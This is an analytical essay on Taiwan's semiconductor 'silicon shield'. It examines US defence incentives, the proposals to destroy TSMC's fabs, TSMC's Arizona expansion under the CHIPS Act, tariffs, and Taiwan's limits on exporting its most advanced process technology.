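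Alexander Benard and David Feith of the Hudson Institute think Taiwan's chips should matter a lot to Washington. In *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, written before Trump met Xi in May 2026, they call the island "the factory floor for U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". They say it now matters for more than its traditional role as an outpost of democracy and a test of American credibility. In *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao notes that Nvidia's newest AI platform relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan and that OpenAI has turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip. Hsiao thinks the AI race has raised Taiwan's value to Washington much more than to Beijing, which wanted the island anyway.

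This is the best case for the American half of the shield, and it has become stronger since *Chip War* came out. It shows that the United States has a large interest in peace, but not that it has a reason to go to war. McCallion replies that a war with China would cost far more than losing the chips. Bloomberg's later estimates support him. Fighting to save the chip supply would roughly double the American loss, from 3.2 to 6.6 percent of GDP, not counting deaths or the risk of nuclear escalation.

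A threat to fight could still be worthwhile if it prevented an attack. If Washington always carried out its threat, the expected loss would be the chance of an attack times 6.6 percent, compared with the chance of a blockade times 3.2 percent without the threat. The threat would therefore have to cut the chance of an attack by more than half to reduce the expected loss. McCallion doubts that it would, and fears that an American build-up could persuade Beijing to strike before its chances of success got worse. On chips alone, his argument is stronger. Defending a democracy or the credibility of American alliances could justify more risk, but those reasons would apply even without TSMC.

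In *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) argues for US restraint, saying that guarding factories in Taiwan cannot justify intervention. He warns that TSMC's huge American investments may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure military protection.

Another drawback for Taiwan is that a promise based on chips can expire. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, proposed defending the island only until the United States no longer needed its semiconductors, a position discussed on a Hoover Institution podcast (2023). Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin, seems aware of this risk. *The Free World Needs Taiwan* (Lin, 2026) starts with the island's elections and civil liberties rather than its chip factories.

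### China's chipmaking as insurance

By mid-2025 Miller was more worried about whether China's dependence on Taiwanese chips would deter it from starting a war. He told Mak that China had "some insurance" because its heavy investment in chip factories had made it less dependent on Taiwan's.

This is compatible with Miller's earlier doubts. If economic costs had no influence on Beijing, insurance against them would make no difference. He must therefore think that Taiwan's chip industry deters Beijing slightly, and that this deterrent is weakening.

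China's own chip industry gives it only limited protection against losing Taiwan's chips. It has progressed mostly in low-end and mid-range chips and is still far behind in advanced ones. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine of its own before 2030. According to Regan, Miller said in February 2026 that no country could make even a "moderately advanced" chip alone. China's fabs still use foreign tools, so the sanctions that would follow an attack would also hurt its domestic chip production.

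Washington has cleared Nvidia to sell its H200 processor to about ten Chinese companies. TSMC makes the H200, so every purchase adds to China's dependence on Taiwan. But according to Hsiao, Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries. If they adopt it, Chinese AI firms would have less to lose in a war. For now, China's own chip production would ease a shortage of ordinary chips but do little for phones or AI.

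American export controls may weaken the shield too, because China has less to lose from a war if it already can't buy the chips. The Taipei Times warned in 2022 that cutting China off completely could leave it with "nothing to lose by invading", and Pham and Scholten want narrower controls for the same reason. They concede that if war is likely soon, keeping China's technology behind may matter more than keeping China dependent. Miller supports controls on the most advanced chips and thinks the threat has grown since 2022, so he has some reason to favor keeping China's technology behind.

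In November 2025, Miller sounded more like Tsai when he said at an industry award ceremony honouring two TSMC leaders that if you have a technology everyone else requires, geopolitics is "just gonna be less impactful", as quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan needs to compete in whole value chain not only in chips*. He was talking about the challenges that the restructuring of supply chains creates for chip companies. Applied to war, the remark would contradict what he had said since 2022. But a firm that everyone needs can get through tariffs and trade disputes more easily than its rivals and still be on an island that an army could invade, so the remark fits with the insurance argument. Miller discussed the shield again in January 2026, from 26:43 in the German Marshall Fund's *Chip Wars Revisited*.

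### The proposal to destroy the fabs

Two American scholars, McKinney and Harris (2021), proposed strengthening the shield by having Taiwan and the United States plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's quarterly, they wanted to deter China without threatening a great-power war or abandoning Taiwan. Making the loss of the fabs certain would leave Taiwan "not just unattractive if ever seized by force, but positively costly to maintain". They argued that China's high-tech industries would stop in the middle of a major war and that the economic costs would last for years after it. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later supported destroying the fabs and compared it to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940.

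Sacks replied in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. His main objection draws on *Chip War*, in which Miller describes the machines of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA as irreplaceable. If China captured the fabs, Washington would not need to destroy them because it could forbid American companies to supply or service them. McCallion adds that an uncontrolled shutdown during the fighting could damage equipment that would take months or years to repair.

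Sacks also thinks the proposal helps Beijing. In early 2023 Chinese state media began to discuss an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the phrase the following month. Taiwanese people who believed it would have less reason to trust the United States or to resist an invasion. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, published in The National Interest, argues that destroying TSMC during a war could also hurt the defenders, because Taiwan needs chips for its own missiles. The article favors a chip embargo on China instead.

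Explosives would be faster than an embargo, and they would work even if some foreign suppliers broke the embargo or China kept older production lines running. That is a small advantage for a threat that Taiwan would have to carry out against its own economy. If Miller is right about the shield, the threat would also do little to deter Beijing, because both depend on China's leaders caring about the loss of Taiwan's chip production.

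## Whether factories in Arizona and elsewhere reduce the danger

Making the chips elsewhere is another way to reduce the danger, but in interviews in 2022 and 2023 Miller said the CHIPS Act would not much change where chips are made, because $39 billion is little when one advanced fab can cost $20 billion. By mid-2025 he was calling the Act "a big deal". He pointed to TSMC's $165 billion plan for Arizona and told Mak that it gave "a meaningful amount of room to maneuver in a worst-case scenario".

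Miller's early comparison made the subsidies look weaker than they were. The $39 billion would cover the full cost of only two fabs, but Washington meant to pay just part of the cost of each project. Dan Kim, the former chief economist of the CHIPS programme, told Miller in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, a podcast from about the start of 2026, that the grants covered roughly 5 to 15 percent of a project's cost. Companies also got a 25 percent tax credit, which has since risen to 35 percent. TSMC's grant of up to $6.6 billion is about a tenth of the $65 billion it had pledged by 2024. At that rate, $39 billion could support about $390 billion of construction.

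Yet when Miller praised the Act, Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors had barely changed, and TSMC had only just started production in Arizona. He had underestimated how much companies would promise to build, but so far he had been right to doubt that production would shift away from Taiwan.

### TSMC in Arizona at the end of 2026

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 with a budget of $12 billion, which grew to $65 billion for three fabs. It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026).

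At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, President Trump put the total at $365 billion and corrected his commerce secretary for saying $265 billion. Huang Chun-kai (2026) reported in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* that TSMC said afterwards it had added nothing since July. Trump had apparently counted the July pledge twice.

Most of the $265 billion that TSMC plans to invest in America is still some way off. Taiwan's economics ministry has approved $44 billion of it since December 2020, about a sixth, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). When an analyst asked about the timetable in July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it "will depend on the market situation", according to LSEG's transcript of the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

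Only one of the fabs is producing chips. The table combines Focus Taiwan reports from January and April 2026 with GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

| Arizona site | Latest reported state |
|---|---|
| First fab (4 nm) | Producing since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second fab (3 nm) | Building complete; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Under construction by January 2026 |
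| Fourth fab and first advanced packaging plant | TSMC was applying for permits in January 2026 |
| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking in December 2026; no public production date |

Taiwan has 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants in operation, and TSMC is building 13 more there over the next several years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The $265 billion plan would give Arizona 12 such plants. If TSMC completes all the planned plants in both places, Arizona will have 12 of the 44, or 27 percent, up from one in 20 today. The plants differ in size and some only do packaging, so these shares are at best a rough guide to output. They suggest Arizona could become a serious second centre while most of the capacity stays in Taiwan.

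The first fab had a difficult start, but Kim says it now makes 4-nanometre chips with competitive yields, meaning that enough of the chips on each wafer work. That removes one common doubt about American chipmaking, but cost is still a drawback. TSMC expects its new foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first, and by 3 to 4 points later. Three points of its second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion is about $1.2 billion. TSMC can afford that with a gross margin of 67.7 percent, though the AI boom is a large part of why the margin is so high. The full extra cost may be larger than the fall in margin, because any premium that customers pay for Arizona chips would offset part of it.

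Staffing could become a problem. TSMC expects the first three fabs to employ 6,000 people directly, and some of the know-how has to come from abroad. Kim worries that foreign engineers may not feel welcome. He recalls images of Korean workers in shackles in Georgia before their deportation, and a Korean commentator's complaint that America seemed to want Korea's money and technology but not its people.

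### What Arizona could make without Taiwan

If Taiwan's exports stopped, the first Arizona fab could keep making 4-nanometre wafers until its supplies ran out. AMD's chief executive said in 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026) that the company has shipped millions of server processors containing chips from this fab. The fab also makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors.

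A Blackwell wafer still needs advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, before it can be used in AI hardware, and TSMC's own plants for this are in Taiwan. Until the Arizona packaging plants open, or another company can take on the work, a cut-off from Taiwan would leave Nvidia with wafers it could not finish. Ordinary server processors need simpler packaging, which is easier to find elsewhere. The Arizona factories therefore reduce the danger least for AI hardware, which depends most on Taiwan.

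The Arizona fabs also rely on supplies from Taiwan. Kim said the CHIPS programme did not have enough money to fully address materials or conventional packaging. Its officials hoped that suppliers would follow the big fabs, but Taiwanese suppliers told Kim to come back when there was a third fab, because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan. TSMC has since begun building its third fab, so more suppliers may now come, but a blockade in the next few years could still stop some of these deliveries.

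The fab also could not switch freely to whatever the country needed most. A factory has to qualify each product, which means proving that it can make the design reliably, and Kim says this takes two to three years for a GPU or a power-management chip. Kim's team debated whether some 28-nanometre capacity in the United States would be worth more than another 3-nanometre fab, and for carmakers it probably would be.

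TSMC's factories in Japan and Germany would help more with older chips. According to TrendForce, the first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, began volume production in late 2024, and a fab in Dresden, Germany, was under construction by late 2025. TSMC told analysts in July that it was adding capacity for image sensors in Japan and for car and industrial chips in Germany. It also plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan. A blockade confined to Taiwan would leave these fabs intact, but Japan would be less safe than Arizona or Germany in a wider war.

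Miller did not tell Mak what his "room to maneuver" would mean in practice. On this evidence, it would mostly be a limited supply of processors to ration. That supply could matter more than its share of world output suggests, because the armed forces and other urgent users could get processors first. But it would not keep the phone or AI industries running near their normal level.

### Who pays for a second source

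Chip buyers have had little reason to pay for production outside Taiwan. Kim contrasts this with memory chips, which follow common standards, so a computer maker can replace one supplier's parts with another's. When he worked at the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, its chief executive wanted some customers to keep other suppliers, so he did not want too large a share of their orders. Processors are custom designs, and qualifying one at two sites means paying twice for much the same work, which gives companies a reason to qualify everything in one place. The CHIPS team considered paying for companies' redesign work.

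Kim thinks a practical alternative is to make one model in Taiwan and another in Arizona. A company that did this would lose only some of its products in a blockade. It would also have engineers who already knew how to work with the Arizona fab.

Demand for AI chips has made buyers more willing to use the Arizona fabs, though not necessarily more worried about a war. Wei said in January 2026 that American customers had urged TSMC to speed up the second Arizona fab, which it brought forward from 2028 to 2027. Customers will take capacity almost anywhere when chips are scarce, but if demand weakens they may go back to the cheapest site, and TSMC has left itself free to slow down. Kim saw this problem early in the CHIPS programme, when he expected a shortage to turn into a glut while the new fabs were still being built.

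Tariffs are one way to make buyers care. Trump says his threat of a 100 percent tariff persuaded TSMC to add $100 billion in 2025, but TSMC declined to tell Mak whether it had. Miller accepts tariffs up to a point, but *Semiconductor Tariffs Will Be Costly. A Better Way to Deal With China*, his 2025 article for Barron's, argues against applying them to chips in general. The United States uses several hundred billion dollars' worth of chips a year, and most are at least partly made abroad. A broad tariff would raise the price of cars, medical devices and data centres, and slow the AI investment that Trump wants.

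Miller proposed an agreement among allies that would cover only the chip industry. Taiwan and South Korea would make binding commitments to build in the United States in return for guaranteed tariff relief. The members would also act together against China's subsidies, using narrow tariffs or other limits on Chinese chips. Miller argues that American firms don't consider chip trade with allies unfair, so a tariff on allied chips would punish the wrong countries. The plan's weakness is that tariff relief is valuable only if the threat of tariffs is believable, so the plan relies on Trump's threats even though it aims to avoid the tariffs themselves.

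In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade and investment deal that resembles the investment half of this plan. NIST says the deal provides $250 billion in direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to the United States. But the first sum included the $100 billion that TSMC had already committed in 2025, according to *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia*.

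It is hard to tell how much the deal has added. NIST presents TSMC's July 2026 pledge as a result of the deal, while Wei told analysts that the reason was strong demand. The American government has reason to claim credit, and a listed company has reason to tell shareholders that it invests for profit. Wei's flexible timetable looks more like an ordinary business plan than the binding commitment Miller asked for. As Miller told Mak about the renegotiation of CHIPS grants, companies won't "do more than is economically rational".

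### How much protection is enough?

National security and intelligence officials asked Kim early on whether the CHIPS money could end American dependence on China and Taiwan. Kim told them that $39 billion could not. The industry invests about $150 billion a year, so the grants equal around 5 percent of its spending over five years. With $3 trillion it might be possible, he said, "but even if I could, why would you?" Making everything at home would be very expensive, and building so much capacity at once would have crashed the market.

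Kim would rather measure security by "time to recovery", the time needed to return to normal supply after a disruption. A country without a suitable fab must build one, train people and then qualify its products, and the last two steps alone take about two years. A country with one working fab already has some of the know-how and can expand from there.

The speed of recovery might matter more than Taiwan's market share. If the world lost 90 percent of its advanced chip output for five years and then recovered fully, it would miss 4.5 years' worth of normal output. Moving a tenth of world production out of Taiwan beforehand would reduce the loss to 80 percent, or 4 years' worth. Cutting the recovery to three years without moving any production would reduce it to 2.7 years' worth. These figures are invented and a real recovery would be gradual, but a modest fab that sped up recovery could be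 worth having even if it hardly changed Taiwan's share.

Miller replied that a country that prepares only for peace can't stand its ground against one that has prepared for war, and has to "fold early" in a crisis, before the recovery begins. He compared this to the Cold War, when each side built thousands of nuclear missiles partly so that it could hold firm at every stage of a confrontation. He also thinks China showed in 2025 that it would take more economic pain than the United States. Its export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, worked even though they hurt China too.

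This exposes a gap in Kim's measure, time to recovery, which suits an earthquake or an invasion that wrecks the fabs. In a quarantine or blockade, the fabs may be intact, and Washington would be deciding within weeks whether to give in. A plan to restore supply in three years would not help it much by then, but stocks of critical parts and a few fabs already running would.

Miller does not say how much preparation would be enough, and he agrees with Kim that nobody should pay $3 trillion today to insure against something that may never happen. That price is ten times the expected loss of $300 billion in the earlier illustration. The illustration leaves out that being able to stand firm could make a crisis less likely, but that benefit would have to be very large to justify the other $2.7 trillion. Kim has the better argument against full self-sufficiency, though Miller makes a stronger case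 that a smaller programme should not be judged only by how quickly supply would return. Kim admitted that he might look foolish in five years if a huge disruption came.

### Does building abroad expose Taiwan?

Many people in Taiwan see TSMC's move to Arizona as a danger in itself. The company's pledge in July 2026 added to fears that the island would lose its advantage in chipmaking as Washington pressed for more chips made in America. If the United States would defend Taiwan partly for its chips, each fab in Phoenix gives it slightly less reason to do so.

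Taipei has responded by limiting what TSMC may take abroad. An amended industrial law lets the authorities attach conditions to companies' investments abroad, and heise online's *Now official* reports that the government planned to use it for an "N minus 1" rule, which limits factories abroad to processes at least one generation behind the best in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* presents the limit as a way to protect the shield. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* reports that officials later considered requiring a gap of two generations, and warns that the wider gap could slow TSMC's American expansion.

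Today's Arizona output would satisfy either version of the rule, since TSMC already makes 3- and 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. The stricter version could become a problem in the second half of 2027, when 3-nanometre production is due to start in Arizona. TSMC does not plan volume production of A14, the successor to its 2-nanometre process, until 2028. Until then, whether 3-nanometre chips would count as two generations behind depends on how officials treat the processes in between.

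These limits protect Taiwan's technical lead better than its share of production. The 2-nanometre process brought in only 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while the 3- and 5-nanometre processes brought in 63 percent. TSMC could therefore move a lot of valuable production abroad without breaking the one-generation rule. The 13 new plants in Taiwan probably do more than the limits do to keep the world dependent on the island. Taiwan's Cabinet cited the plants in July as a reason to expect most of TSMC's capacity and its most advanced technology to stay.

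Miller replies to critics that full relocation is not plausible. Even the complete Arizona plan would leave nearly three quarters of the sites in Taiwan, which supports his view. It also means that the plan is too small to end American dependence on Taiwan or to spare the United States a severe shock if Taiwan's fabs stop.

Fabs in Arizona would also do little to replace the chips China would lose in a war over Taiwan. A war would probably bring sanctions, so Chinese companies could not count on buying from the Arizona fabs instead. If building abroad weakens Taiwan's "silicon shield", it does so mainly by changing what the United States would do.

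The Taiwanese critics fear that a United States with its own fabs would care less about Taiwan. Miller's reply to Kim implies instead that it would be harder to blackmail and so better able to stand by Taiwan. The critics are right if chips are the main reason Washington would help. If Washington has other reasons but might set them aside to keep its chip supply, Miller is right. His position is consistent, since he thinks the American commitment to Taiwan came before chips.
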